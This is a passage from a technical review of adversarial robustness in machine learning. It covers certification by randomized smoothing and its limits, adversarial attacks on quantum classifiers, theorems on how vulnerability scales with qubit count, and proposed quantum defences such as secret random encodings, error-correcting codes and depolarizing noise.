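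With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p_A = 0.9$, the certified radius is about 0.64, since $\Phi^{-1}(0.9) \approx 1.28$. A change of 8/255 in all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image has an $\ell_2$ length of $\sqrt{3072} \times 8/255 \approx 1.74$, almost three times the certified radius. A change of length 0.64 spread evenly over the image alters each value by only about 3/255. Certifying a radius of 1.74 at this noise level would require $p_A \approx 0.99975$.

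More noise increases the certified radius for a given share of the votes, but it also makes the copies harder to classify, so the share falls. The effect is smaller for large photographs because they remain recognisable under more noise.

### What sampling costs

Nobody can compute $p_A$ exactly for a neural network. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to guess the winning class and 100,000 more to estimate its share. They then replaced $p_A$ with a lower bound that holds with 99.9 percent confidence, so a given certificate has at most a 0.1 percent chance of being wrong. Using more copies tightens the bound and enlarges the certified radius. In the example above, the radius is about 0.56 if 900 of 1,000 copies are classified as A, and about 0.63 if 90,000 of 100,000 are.

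The number of copies also limits the radius that can be certified with this confidence. Even if all the copies agree, the radius is at most about $3.8\sigma$ with 100,000 copies and about $2.5\sigma$ with 1,000. On a 2018 graphics card, certifying one image took 15 seconds for CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds for ImageNet.

Prediction without a certificate is much faster. With 100 copies, an ImageNet prediction took 0.15 seconds, but the classifier abstained on 12 percent of the images because the vote was too close. With 10,000 copies it abstained on 1 percent. Although a change just inside the certified radius cannot make another class win the true vote, an attacker can use one to make the vote so close that the classifier usually abstains.

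### What the certificate leaves out

The Shadow Attack, from *Breaking certified defenses* (2020), makes a change that is much larger than the certified radius but hard to notice. According to *Opportunities and Challenges in Deep Learning Adversarial Robustness* (2020), the attack raises the loss while penalising strong colours, abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels and changes that differ between the colour channels. The result is mostly a smooth lightening or darkening, like a shadow.

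The attack also moves the image far from any decision boundary. Suppose the original photograph of a dog had a certified radius of 0.64, and 99 percent of the noisy copies of the altered photograph get the label "cat". At $\sigma = 0.5$, the altered photograph then has a certified radius of 1.16. This certificate is valid, because every image within 1.16 of the altered one does get the label "cat", but it doesn't guarantee that the label is correct.

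On a test set, researchers know the true labels and count only correct answers as certified. Someone classifying a new image doesn't know its true label, so a large radius may give them false confidence in a wrong one. *Position* (2025) argues more generally that certified robustness does not yet make a model secure.

### Certified results in 2025 and 2026

Recent versions of smoothing put a diffusion model in front of an ordinary classifier to remove the noise from each copy before the vote. The proof still holds because it applies to any base classifier, including one that removes noise first.

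*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) replaces the single noise level used for all images with one chosen for each image. One smoothed classifier picks the noise level and another chooses the label. The proof needs the noise level to stay the same for all images within the certified radius, so the final radius is the smaller of the two classifiers' radii. The team also checked its proofs in Lean, a proof-checking language. Certification took 22.58 seconds per image, compared with 14.07 for ordinary smoothing.

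The table shows the percentage of CIFAR-10 images that these methods classified correctly and certified at various $\ell_2$ radii, using 10,000 noisy copies.

| Noise level $\sigma$ | 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 86.61 | 57.02 | 35.30 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 73.49 | 49.46 | 38.20 | 19.54 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 47.98 | 32.17 | 25.16 | 14.49 | 7.32 |
| Chosen for each image | 70.53 | 45.27 | 34.15 | 17.84 | 8.83 |

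Some of the zeros are due to sampling. With 10,000 noisy copies of each image, the largest radius that can be certified is about $3.2\sigma$, or 1.6 at $\sigma = 0.5$, so no image could be certified at 1.75, however robust it was. Choosing the noise level for each image avoids these sudden drops, though a fixed level of 0.5 did better at radii from 0.5 to 1.25. The classifier in the last row also had extra training that the fixed-noise classifiers did not.

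Certified accuracy on ImageNet has improved more clearly. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues certified 49 percent at a radius of 0.5 and 37 percent at 1.0. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) reports 74 and 64 percent at the same radii, and 56 percent at 1.5. These radii are still small for such large images. Changing every value of a 224 × 224 photograph by 4/255, the usual ImageNet budget, produces a perturbation with an $\ell_2$ length of about 6.1.

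The most striking recent figures come from *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026), which reports 76.1 percent certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an $\ell_1$ radius of 3 (the $\ell_1$ norm adds up the sizes of all the changes). The best earlier method in its comparison has 29.2 percent. It also certifies almost ten times faster because it passes the noise through a linear approximation of the network. Cohen and colleagues' proof relies on the votes of the real network, whereas a certificate based on an approximation depends on how accurate that approximation is, so the new figures may not be guarantees in the same sense.

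### Measured and guaranteed accuracy

Adversarial training scores much higher than randomized smoothing at the usual $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255. The record network keeps 73.71 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, while smoothing certifies under 9 percent at an $\ell_2$ radius of 1.75, which is just large enough to cover every change within that budget. The comparison puts smoothing at a disadvantage, because this radius also covers many changes outside the $\ell_\infty$ budget, such as turning one value from 0 to 1. The gap is smaller at an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5, where the 20 networks that Bunzel took from RobustBench average 76.36 percent under AutoAttack and smoothing certifies 57.02 percent.

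The 73.71 percent is an upper bound on robust accuracy, and a new attack could lower it, as BPDA lowered the score of MeanSparse. The 57.02 percent is a lower bound that holds against every attack within the radius, apart from a small statistical error, so the true robust accuracy of the smoothed classifier may be higher.

RobustBench lists a small five-layer network from 2020, trained so that its robustness can be verified, with a proven accuracy of 32.24 percent at 8/255. Its accuracy under AutoAttack is 32.64 percent, so its true robust accuracy is known to within 0.4 points. But it classifies only 44.73 percent of unaltered images correctly. Sun and colleagues note that such exact guarantees scale poorly to large models, so the top-ranked networks have an upper bound on their robust accuracy but no useful lower bound.

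## Attacks on quantum classifiers and the effect of more qubits

In 2020 physicists ran standard evasion attacks on simulated quantum classifiers and reduced their accuracy on handwritten digits from 98 percent to 0. A 2019 theoretical paper had argued that quantum classifiers become exponentially easier to attack as they gain qubits. The argument applies to random quantum states, but states that encode images or other real data are far from random.

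### The first attacks

Lu, Duan and Deng (2020), in *Quantum Adversarial Machine Learning*, shrank MNIST digits to 16 × 16 pixels and used amplitude encoding to store the 256 values in eight qubits. One or two more qubits held the answer. The circuit had 10 to 40 layers. They simulated the whole classifier on an ordinary computer. It told 1s from 9s with 98 percent accuracy and sorted 1s, 3s, 7s and 9s with about 92 percent accuracy.

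The attacks worked as they do on neural networks, with the circuit's rotation angles in place of the weights and the quantum state in place of the image. Lu and colleagues used the one-step attack FGSM and the basic iterative method (BIM), which resembles PGD without the random start. They measured how close the altered state $\psi'$ was to the original $\psi$ by the fidelity,

$$F = |\langle \psi' | \psi \rangle|^2,$$

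which is 1 for identical states and 0 for states that a measurement can tell apart with certainty.

| Data | Accuracy before (%) | Attack | Accuracy after (%) | Mean fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 1 and 9 | 98 | BIM, 3 steps | 15.6 | 0.923 |
| Digits 1 and 9 | 98 | FGSM | 0 | 0.901 |
| Digits 1, 3, 7 and 9 | 92 | BIM, 3 steps | 23.7 | 0.943 |
| Digits 1, 3, 7 and 9 | 92 | FGSM | 0 | 0.528 |
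| Phases of cold atoms | about 90 | BIM, 3 steps | 31.6 | 0.988 |
| Phases of cold atoms | about 90 | FGSM | 6.3 | 0.952 |

FGSM did better than BIM here because it moved the states further, so its success is not a sign of gradient masking. With five steps, BIM also reduced accuracy on 1s and 9s to 0.

A fidelity of 0.9 allows a fairly large change to an image. With amplitude encoding, the fidelity is the squared cosine of the angle between the two images, treated as vectors. At a fidelity of 0.901, the length of the change is about 32 percent of the length of the image. Fooling an undefended neural network on MNIST takes an $\ell_2$ change of about 1.45 on average, which is roughly 15 percent of the length of a typical digit. However, FGSM does not search for the smallest change that works, so these results do not show that the quantum classifier was harder to fool than the neural network.

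Lu and colleagues also attacked a classifier whose inputs were quantum states from the start. It was about 98 percent accurate at deciding whether a chain of eight magnetic spins was in an ordered or a disordered phase. Ten steps of BIM reduced its accuracy to 0, even for states far from the transition between the phases.

An attacker doesn't need a quantum computer to make adversarial examples for a quantum classifier. Images built to fool two classical neural networks lowered the accuracy of the quantum classifier that distinguishes four digits from 92 percent to between 52 and 68 percent. Random noise reduced accuracy much less than the attacks did, and accuracy fell only gradually as noise lowered the fidelity.

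Restricting the attacker to a separate small rotation of each qubit made the attack less efficient. After six steps, accuracy on 1s and 9s was still about 14 percent, although the fidelity had dropped to 0.2. Such rotations are easier to carry out in a laboratory than a joint change to all the qubits.

### Attacks on real quantum processors

Ren, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Experimental quantum adversarial learning with programmable superconducting qubits*, ran these attacks on quantum hardware. They used ten qubits of a 36-qubit superconducting chip and fooled classifiers of both medical images and quantum states. One classifier had to distinguish two phases of a quantum system. West and colleagues report that its accuracy fell from 100 percent on the original states to 25 percent on the adversarial ones, where guessing would give 50 percent.

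Jin, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Realizing Quantum Adversarial Defense on a Trapped-ion Quantum Processor*, used a single barium ion as their qubit. Their circuit fed the data into the qubit repeatedly, applying trained rotations each time. One version first compressed each digit image to a few numbers, and the other processed small patches of the image directly. A black-box attack generated random images, kept those that best fooled the classifier while resembling the original digit, and mixed and altered them for up to 500 rounds.

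In simulation, the attack lowered the compressing version's accuracy on 0s and 1s from 99.6 to 45 percent. On the ion, the patch-based version scored 92 percent on ordinary images and 88 percent on adversarial ones. Each of these two scores comes from 100 images and has a sampling error of about three points, so the experiment is too small to measure the drop precisely.

A stronger attack might do much better. Jin and colleagues avoided gradients because they considered the classifier non-differentiable. But their formula describes the circuit as a series of rotations whose angles are weighted sums of pixel values, which ordinary software can differentiate. A white-box attacker could probably run PGD on a simulation and then use the resulting images against the ion.

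*Experimental robustness benchmarking of quantum neural networks on a superconducting quantum processor* (2025) extended hardware tests to 20 qubits, using an attack designed for noisy devices. It reports that the quantum classifiers were more robust than classical neural networks and attributes this to noise in the hardware. It also warns that noise can hide how effective an attack is, so part of the measured robustness might come from a weakened attack.

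### Points near the equator

The argument that more qubits make a classifier more vulnerable comes from the geometry of high-dimensional spheres. If a point is chosen at random on a sphere of radius 1 in $D$ dimensions, the squares of its $D$ coordinates add up to 1. Each square is therefore $1/D$ on average, and the point's typical height above or below the equator is $1/\sqrt{D}$. That height is about 0.58 in three dimensions, 0.32 in ten and 0.03 in 1,024, so in high dimensions nearly all of the sphere's surface lies close to the equator.

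Suppose a classifier gives one label to the northern hemisphere of a unit sphere and another to the southern. In 1,024 dimensions, an attacker can push a typical point across the boundary by moving it about 0.03. The same is true of any other equator, since the sphere looks the same from every direction. A more complicated boundary that also divides the sphere in half does not help the defender, because no such boundary has fewer points close to it than an equator. Mathematicians call this concentration of measure.

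A state of $n$ qubits has $d = 2^n$ complex coefficients. Each is made up of two real numbers, so the state is described by $2^{n+1}$ real numbers whose squares add up to 1. The state is therefore a point on a sphere in $2^{n+1}$ dimensions, and the typical distance to an equator shrinks roughly as $2^{-n/2}$.

### How fast the needed change shrinks

Liu and Wittek (2019), in *Vulnerability of quantum classification to adversarial perturbations*, turned this into a theorem for any quantum classifier, whatever its circuit. They describe a random state as the result of applying a random operation $U$ to a fixed starting state, and let the attacker replace $U$ with a nearby operation $V$. Their measure of distance is the Hilbert-Schmidt distance, $\epsilon^2 = \mathrm{Tr}\big[(U-V)^\dagger(U-V)\big]$. If an attack may succeed on at most a share $R$ of the states, the attacker's budget has to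 satisfy

$$\epsilon^2 < \frac{4}{d}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{2}{\mu\,(1-R)}\right),$$

where $\mu$ is the classifier's error rate without an attack. (A later version of the bound has a slightly larger constant.) For a fixed error rate, the permitted budget shrinks as $1/\sqrt{d} = 2^{-n/2}$, which agrees with the picture of the sphere.

Later papers often quote a faster rate, $2^{-n}$, for the distance between the states themselves. Liu and Wittek's proof gets this rate by converting the distance between operations into an overlap between states, using the inequality

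$$\epsilon^2 \ge 2d\,\big(1 - |\langle\psi|\psi'\rangle|\big).$$

This inequality appears to be wrong. With ten qubits, $d = 1{,}024$. If $U$ does nothing, and $V$ turns one basis state into a second, turns the second into minus the first, and leaves the other 1,022 alone, the squared distance between $U$ and $V$ is 4. But $V$ moves the first state to the second, which has no overlap with it, so the inequality would require a squared distance of at least 2,048. A small $\epsilon$ implies only that no single state moves by more than $\epsilon$, so the rate for states is also $2^{-n/2}$.

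Dowling, West and colleagues (2024) also quote $2^{-n}$ in *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Quantum Classifiers*, but one of their results supports the slower rate. The sign of a state's score decides its label, and they note that a random state typically gets a score of about $2^{-n/2}$. They also prove that an attacker can't change the sign without moving the state by at least the size of the score, so a typical random state needs a change of at least about $2^{-n/2}$.

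The correction also lowers the estimated number of copies needed to detect tampering with a quantum state. Liu and Wittek imagine someone who orders copies of a known state from an untrusted supplier and wants to rule out a harmful change. By their estimate, the number of copies needed for this check grows at least as $d^4$. With the corrected rate, the same method gives $d^2$. For ten qubits, this means about a million copies instead of a trillion, ignoring constants, but the number of copies still grows exponentially with the number of qubits.

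### Real data are not random states

Liao, Convy and colleagues (2020), in *Robust in Practice*, objected that nobody needs to classify random states. In the version of phase encoding that they used, the qubit for pixel $i$ is

$$|\phi_i\rangle = \cos\!\big(\tfrac{\pi}{2}u_i\big)|0\rangle + \sin\!\big(\tfrac{\pi}{2}u_i\big)|1\rangle,$$

where $u_i$ is the pixel value between 0 and 1. Ten numbers describe an encoded image of ten pixels, whereas a general ten-qubit state takes 2,046. The encoded images thus occupy a vanishingly small part of the sphere, and an average over the whole sphere can't determine how vulnerable they are.

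To model real data, Liao and colleagues assumed that a smooth generator produces the images from a list of random numbers, each drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If a flat boundary divides the possible lists in half, a typical list is within about 1 of it, and this distance does not shrink as the list gets longer. Because the generator is smooth, a limited change to the list produces a limited change to the image.

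The encoding then determines how far the quantum state moves. Liao and colleagues measured this with the trace norm of the difference between two states, which is $2\sqrt{1-F}$ for states like these and ranges from 0 to 2. If an attacker spreads a total change of $D$ evenly over $n$ pixels, the distance is

$$2\sqrt{1-\cos^{2n}\!\Big(\frac{\pi D}{2n}\Big)} \approx \frac{\pi D}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

With $D = 1$, this is 0.94 for 10 qubits and 0.44 for 50. The needed change shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{n}$ if $D$ stays the same. The table compares the rates without constants.

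| Rate | 10 qubits | 50 qubits | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1/\sqrt{n}$, encoded images | 0.32 | 0.14 | 2.2-fold |
| $2^{-n/2}$, random states | 0.031 | $3.0 \times 10^{-8}$ | about a million-fold |
| $2^{-n}$, random states as often quoted | 0.00098 | $8.9 \times 10^{-16}$ | about a trillion-fold |

A 50-qubit classifier with scores of about $3 \times 10^{-8}$ would be useless even without an attacker, because distinguishing such a score from zero takes around $10^{15}$ shots. Training is supposed to give real inputs much larger scores.

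However, the result of Liao and colleagues is an upper limit on robustness, so an attacker never needs a change much larger than this limit but may need a far smaller one. They note that some classical networks are 10 to 100 times less robust than a similar bound allows. Their result removes an argument that vulnerability grows exponentially with the number of qubits, but it doesn't show that quantum classifiers are robust on real data.

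They also proposed a defence with a proven lower limit on how much an attacker must change the state to alter the label. The defender measures each qubit separately, finds the image whose encoding best fits the measurements, and classifies that image instead. Like Defense-GAN, this replaces a suspicious input with the nearest legitimate one. For 50 qubits, if changing the label takes a distance of 0.5 between encoded images, the proof guarantees only that an attacker who can change the state arbitrarily must change it by more than 0.0006. The defence also gives no protection against an attacker who alters the pixels before encoding, because the altered image is a valid image and the defence returns it unchanged.

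### Guarantees against attackers who change only the data

Dowling and colleagues study this second kind of attacker, who can change the classical data but not the quantum state directly. Their classifier chooses between two classes by the sign of a score $y$, which is the average result of a measurement that returns 1 or −1. They prove that every state within a trace-norm distance of $|y|$ from the original gets the same label. This is because a circuit can't push two states further apart, and the scores of two states can't differ by more than the distance between the states. For example, a score of 0.5 can't become negative unless the attacker moves the state by at least 0.5.

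This certificate applies to each input separately and holds for any circuit, even a noisy one. How much it protects an image depends on the encoding. Suppose an attacker changes all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255. With phase encoding, which uses the pixel values as angles, the state moves by 1.95 out of a possible 2, and the certificate is worthless. With a score of 0.5, it would cover changes of only about 1/255 per value. With amplitude encoding, the same attack moves the state of an image with a root-mean-square pixel value of 0.5 by at most about 0.13, so the image is safe if its score is larger than that.

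The certificate is therefore most useful for amplitude encoding and large scores. Lu and colleagues used amplitude encoding and still saw accuracy fall to 0. This is consistent with the theorem, because a fidelity of 0.901 corresponds to a distance of 0.63, and only images with scores above 0.63 would have been safe from a change of that size.

Dowling and colleagues argue that a well-trained classifier will have large scores on new data. They conclude that if the average score in favour of the right class exceeds 0.5 on a large enough training set, changes smaller than 0.25 will almost always fail. But the average could exceed 0.5 even if nearly two thirds of the images scored below 0.25, so the defender has to check each image's score.

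### Scrambling and chaos

Dowling and colleagues also consider attackers who make large changes to only a few values. With amplitude encoding, this usually moves the state very little, so the certificate above still applies. With phase encoding, changing one pixel can turn its qubit into a completely different state. Protection then depends on whether the circuit scrambles information, which means spreading a change in one qubit over all the others.

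For an attack $W$ on a few qubits, they prove that the probability of changing the score by at least $\delta$ is no more than

$$\frac{C}{(d+1)\,\delta^2}.$$

Here $C$ measures how strongly $W$ interferes with the final measurement once the circuit has run. Physicists use this quantity, an out-of-time-order correlator, to study scrambling. Suppose the label comes from qubit 1 and the gates connect only neighbouring qubits. After ten layers, a change to qubit 40 has not reached qubit 1, so $C = 0$ and the attack does not affect the label. For the same reason, the classifier cannot use the information in the pixel encoded in qubit 40.

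The proof assumes that the inputs are spread over all possible states almost as evenly as random ones. Liao and colleagues rejected this assumption for real data, and Dowling and colleagues acknowledge that it will not hold in general. They also cite evidence that trained quantum circuits tend to scramble, in which case $C$ is large and the theorem gives little protection.

Strong scrambling may help against universal attacks, which apply the same change to every input. With phase encoding, an attacker who can alter only the data can rotate each qubit separately but cannot entangle them. A chaotic circuit makes the final measurement depend on the input qubits in a highly entangled way, so reversing every label may require an entangling operation. Dowling and colleagues prove a version of this for attacks that reverse the sign of every score without changing its size, but it is a conjecture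 for universal attacks that only need to change the labels.

Their simulations support the conjecture. They trained attackers on 32,000 inputs and tested them on 10,000 others, using random circuits of increasing depth. For circuits with more than six qubits, the attackers eventually did no better than a random change. Attackers did better against a classifier trained on handwritten 0s and 1s, though deeper circuits again reduced their success. This task doesn't need such deep circuits, since a few layers already give high accuracy.

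Chaos and scrambling are different properties. Clifford circuits, which ordinary computers can simulate efficiently, can scramble information but always have a universal attack under a suitable encoding. Even a proof of the full conjecture would not protect against PGD, the usual white-box attack, because PGD computes a separate change for each image. Only the certificate based on the score applies to PGD.

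### Quantum adversarial training

Lu and colleagues applied adversarial training to quantum classifiers almost unchanged, except that the attacker uses an operation that may alter the quantum state only slightly. In each round, they attacked the current classifier with three steps of BIM, then updated its rotation angles using both the original and the altered digits. After training, the simulated classifier labelled more than 98 percent of both kinds correctly. West and colleagues also count Ren and colleagues' hardware experiments among the promising early results for this method.

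Lu et al. and West et al. both point out that the same attack produced the training and test examples, so another attack might do better, as PGD did against a classical network trained with FGSM. The BIM attack used in training was also weaker than the one that had reduced accuracy to 0, with three steps of size 0.05 instead of five of size 0.1. The 98 percent accuracy therefore shows that the classifier learned to resist one mild attack, and its robust accuracy could be much lower.

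Lu and colleagues expected adversarial training to protect better against white-box attacks than black-box ones because of gradient masking. As a next step, they suggested a quantum version of Defense-GAN, which they described as effective against both kinds of attack. However, other researchers had already broken the original Defense-GAN.

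## Random encodings and noise as quantum defences

West and colleagues note that seemingly strong classical defences kept failing against better attacks, so they want quantum defences that come with proofs. Sen (2026), in *Quantum-Enhanced Adversarial Robustness in Artificial Intelligence*, also notes that some classical defences fail against adaptive attacks. Razavi-Far, Meymani and colleagues (2026), whose survey is also called *Quantum Adversarial Machine Learning*, warn that masked gradients may stop simple attacks on a quantum classifier but not cleverer ones. Yet they describe one prominent quantum defence as strong protection, even though it hides gradients on purpose.

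### A secret random encoding

Gong, Yuan and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing Quantum Adversarial Robustness by Randomized Encodings*, designed this defence for quantum data in transit. Alice prepares a quantum state $|\psi\rangle$ and sends it to Bob, who runs the classifier, but Eve can alter the state on the way. Before sending it, Alice applies an operation $E$, picked at random from a secret codebook she shares with Bob, and she tells him which one she used. Bob applies the inverse, $E^\dagger$, before classifying. If Eve does nothing, the two operations cancel and accuracy stays the same. If she applies an operation $U$, Bob classifies $E^\dagger U E|\psi\rangle$.

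The codebook has to be a unitary 2-design. This is a set of operations, each with a probability, that gives the same averages as completely random operations in any formula that contains the operation and its inverse at most twice each. The mean and variance of Eve's gradient are averages of this kind, so they are the same as they would be for a completely random encoding. Each operation on $n$ qubits can be implemented with about $n^2$ gates.

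The random encoding puts Eve on a barren plateau, a region where a circuit's gradients shrink exponentially as the number of qubits grows. Barren plateaus usually make large quantum circuits hard to train, but Bob avoids this problem by training his classifier on states without the encoding.

### What the theorem proves

Eve builds $U$ from gates of the form $e^{-i\theta_l A_l}$, where $\theta_l$ is an adjustable angle and $A_l$ determines the kind of rotation. She starts from angles at which $U$ does nothing and looks for changes that raise the loss $L$. Gong and colleagues prove that the slope for each angle is zero on average over the encoders, and that its variance satisfies

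$$\mathrm{Var}\left[\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_l}\right] \le \frac{2\,\mathrm{Tr}(A_l^2)}{d^2-1}\,\langle H^2\rangle, \qquad d = 2^n,$$

where $H$ is the measurement that gives the loss. For an ordinary rotation gate and a measurement that returns 1 or −1, $\mathrm{Tr}(A_l^2) = d/4$ and $\langle H^2\rangle = 1$. The variance is then at most about $1/(2d)$, and a typical slope is at most about $1/\sqrt{2d}$.

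Eve can only estimate the slope from repeated shots, and after $N$ shots her random error is about $1/\sqrt{N}$. She therefore needs about $2d$ shots before the slope is even as large as the error:

| Qubits | Typical slope | Shots for one angle |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.18 | 32 |
| 10 | 0.022 | 2,000 |
| 20 | 0.0007 | 2 million |
| 30 | 0.00002 | 2 billion |
| 50 | 0.00000002 | $2 \times 10^{15}$ |

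The theorem assumes that Eve chooses her gates without knowing which encoder Alice picked, and it covers only the slope at her starting point. Gong and colleagues simulated classifiers with 4 to 14 qubits that distinguish two phases of a magnetic system, and the variance of Eve's gradients fell exponentially, as predicted. They did not measure how often her attacks succeeded in these simulations.

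Liu and Wittek showed that the change needed to fool a classifier on random states shrinks as $1/\sqrt{d}$. Gong and colleagues argued that their defence is safe from this because Eve's gradient shrinks faster, as $1/d$. However, $1/d$ is the rate for the gradient's variance, so the gradient itself typically shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{d}$, no faster than the change Eve needs.

A simpler version encodes small blocks of qubits separately, which takes only about $n$ gates. With two-qubit blocks, the bound on the variance shrinks as $3^{-n/2}$ instead of $2^{-n}$. But the proof requires each of Eve's gates to act on every block, so the theorem does not cover an attack as simple as rotating a single qubit.

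### Testing the encoding as an attacker would

Suppose that Eve learns the encoder $E$, and that an operation $W$ fools Bob's classifier when there is no encoding. She applies $EWE^\dagger$ to the encoded state. Bob's decoding then gives

$$E^\dagger\,(E W E^\dagger)\,E|\psi\rangle = W|\psi\rangle,$$

which his classifier mislabels. The encoding does not change distances between states, so the attack needs exactly as large a change as before. Every adversarial example for the undefended classifier therefore still exists in encoded form. The theorem limits the gradients that Eve can see without knowing the encoder, and does not remove any adversarial examples.

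The defence gives no protection against an attacker who changes an image's pixels before Alice encodes it, because the encoding and decoding cancel and the altered image reaches the classifier intact. The attacker doesn't need to know the encoder. They can run PGD on a simulation of the classifier or transfer adversarial images from a classical network, as Lu and colleagues did.

The defence works much better against an attacker who, like Eve, does not know the encoder. Averaging over the random choices (EOT) broke many classical defences because some changes to the input fooled the classifier under most of those choices. Razavi-Far and colleagues describe the same attack on quantum defences that add random noise to a circuit's parameters. But averaging over Gong and colleagues' encoders gives Eve a gradient of exactly zero at her starting point.

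A standard property of 2-designs gives an even stronger argument for the defence. For an input state $\rho$, the average result of Eve's operation over all encoders is

$$\lambda\,\rho + (1-\lambda)\,\frac{I}{d}, \qquad \lambda = \frac{|\mathrm{Tr}\,U|^2-1}{d^2-1},$$

where $I/d$ is a state of pure noise. If Alice picks a new encoder for every copy of the input, Eve's attack only adds noise on average, however she designed it. Attacks that avoid gradients do no better.

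For example, if Eve rotates one of ten qubits by 90 degrees, $\lambda$ is about 0.5. If pure noise gives both labels equally often, a score of 0.6 falls to 0.3 and the label stays the same. Lu and colleagues reduced accuracy to 0 with changes that left a fidelity of about 0.9. If Eve's changes left the same average fidelity, they would lower the scores by only about a tenth. She could still flip a qubit completely, which brings $\lambda$ close to 0 and makes Bob's answer essentially random, but she cannot steer it towards a label she has chosen.

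The encoder therefore works much like a cryptographic key. It meets both of Carlini and colleagues' conditions for a legitimate secret, because Alice can easily replace it and a fresh random choice reveals nothing about the next one. Reusing an encoder is riskier, since Eve could send known states through it and gradually work out what it does. Razavi-Far and colleagues mention no attack on the scheme in their account of it. The scheme may well protect data in transit, but this protection comes from the secret that Alice and Bob share and does not make the classifier itself more robust.

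### Secret error-correcting codes

Gong and colleagues also propose hiding the data in an error-correcting code, which spreads each logical qubit, the unit the classifier uses, over several physical qubits. The smallest code that can correct any error on a single qubit uses five physical qubits. Eve then has to damage at least two of the five to damage the logical qubit, and if she doesn't know which physical qubits belong together, she will rarely hit two from the same group.

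If each group has $n_0$ physical qubits and Eve alters a share $\tau$ of all the physical qubits, the expected share of damaged logical qubits is at most about $n_0(n_0-1)\tau^2$. With five qubits per group, altering 1 percent of the physical qubits damages at most about 0.2 percent of the logical qubits on average. Adding more layers of encoding lowers this share further.

The guarantee for a single input is weaker, because a bound that holds with 90 percent probability has to be ten times larger. In this example that bound is 2 percent, which is worse than using no code. The code provably helps at this confidence only if Eve alters less than 0.5 percent of the qubits. The proof also assumes that the altered qubits are randomly placed. If Eve knows the code, she can target two qubits in the same group, and Gong and colleagues acknowledge that the larger system then becomes more vulnerable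 than the original one.

### Guarantees from depolarizing noise

Du, Hsieh and colleagues (2020), in *Quantum noise protects quantum classifiers against adversaries*, give a proof that does not depend on a secret. They use depolarizing noise, which replaces the quantum state with pure noise with probability $p$. If the classifier has $K$ classes and would return class $k$ with probability $y_k$ without noise, the probability becomes

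$$\tilde y_k = \frac{p}{K} + (1-p)\,y_k.$$

The proof uses quantum differential privacy, a limit on how much a small change to the input can affect the probability of any outcome. Let $\tau$ be the trace distance between the original and altered states. It runs from 0 to 1 and is half the trace-norm distance that Liao and colleagues used. The noise gives each outcome a probability of at least $p/D$, where $D$ is 2 if the classifier measures one qubit. The attacker can add at most $(1-p)\tau$ to this, so no probability can grow or shrink by more than a factor of

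$$e^{\varepsilon} = 1 + \frac{D\,(1-p)\,\tau}{p}.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ measures privacy and is not a perturbation budget. In the worst case, the probability of the right label shrinks by a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$ and the runner-up's probability grows by the same factor. The right label therefore remains the most probable if it starts out more than $e^{2\varepsilon}$ times as probable as the runner-up.

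Du and colleagues tested the bound on a simulated classifier for two species of iris flower. Without noise, the classifier gave the right label for one test flower a probability of 58.9 percent. With $p = 0.5$, this fell to 54.5 percent, making the right label 1.20 times as probable as the wrong one. For a trace distance of 0.02, the required ratio is $e^{2\varepsilon} = 1.04^2 \approx 1.08$, so the label was guaranteed not to change, and an iterative FGSM attack failed to change it. At a distance of 0.2, the required ratio is 1.96, and the attack succeeded.

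Du and colleagues conclude that more noise makes the classifier more robust. But they also prove that depolarizing noise leaves every label unchanged if Bob knows the exact probabilities. This applies to altered inputs too, so the noisy classifier has exactly the same adversarial examples as the noiseless one. The noise only raises the distance that this method can certify:

| Noise $p$ | Probability of right label (%) | Largest distance certified | Shots, relative to no noise |
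|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 58.0 | 0.010 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 54.5 | 0.047 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 50.9 | 0.081 | 100 |

Without any noise, Dowling and colleagues' score-based certificate for the same flower is 0.089, the amount by which the flower's probability exceeds one half. The noise-based bound never exceeds this value, but approaches it as $p$ approaches 1.

Noise makes the label harder to read. With $p = 0.5$, an attack within the certified distance of 0.02 changed the label when the simulation used 50 shots, but not when it used 500 or 5,000. Noise also accumulates in deep circuits. At 1 percent noise per layer, 37 percent of the original score remains after 100 layers and 0.7 percent after 500. At 500 layers, the classifier needs over 20,000 times as many shots as it would without noise.

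Some classifiers measure all of their qubits, so $D = 2^n$. With ten qubits and $p = 0.5$, the flower's certified distance would shrink from 0.047 to about 0.0001. The noise may even change these classifiers' labels. If a classifier chooses a class only when every qubit reads 0, pure noise almost never gives this result, so a probability of 60 percent falls to about 30 percent.

Better hardware would also weaken this certificate. West and colleagues expect practical quantum classifiers to need error correction, which can make errors arbitrarily rare once the physical error rate falls below about 0.5 percent. At $p = 0.001$, the flower's certified distance would be only 0.0001. Defenders could add noise deliberately, but the score alone would give them a larger certificate.

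### Guarantees from hypothesis testing

*Optimal Provable Robustness of Quantum Classification via Quantum Hypothesis Testing* (Weber, Liu and colleagues, 2020) starts from the fact that no measurement can perfectly distinguish two overlapping quantum states. A classifier that gives different labels to an original state and an altered version of it is a test that distinguishes them. If even the best test with the classifier's error rate on the original state would recognise the altered state less than half the time, the classifier must give both states the same label.

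With two classes, let $p_A$ be the probability of the predicted label. Weber and colleagues prove that the label cannot change as long as the fidelity $F$ between the original and altered states satisfies

$$F > \frac12 + \sqrt{p_A(1-p_A)}.$$

For $p_A = 0.9$, the fidelity has to stay above 0.8. If the state is drawn as an arrow, the probability of label A is the squared cosine of the angle between the arrow and a direction that always gives A. A probability of 0.9 corresponds to an angle of 18.4 degrees, and the label changes at 45 degrees, where the probability is one half. The attacker therefore has to turn the arrow by at least 26.6 degrees. The fidelity after a turn of 26.6 degrees is the squared cosine of that angle, which is 0.8.

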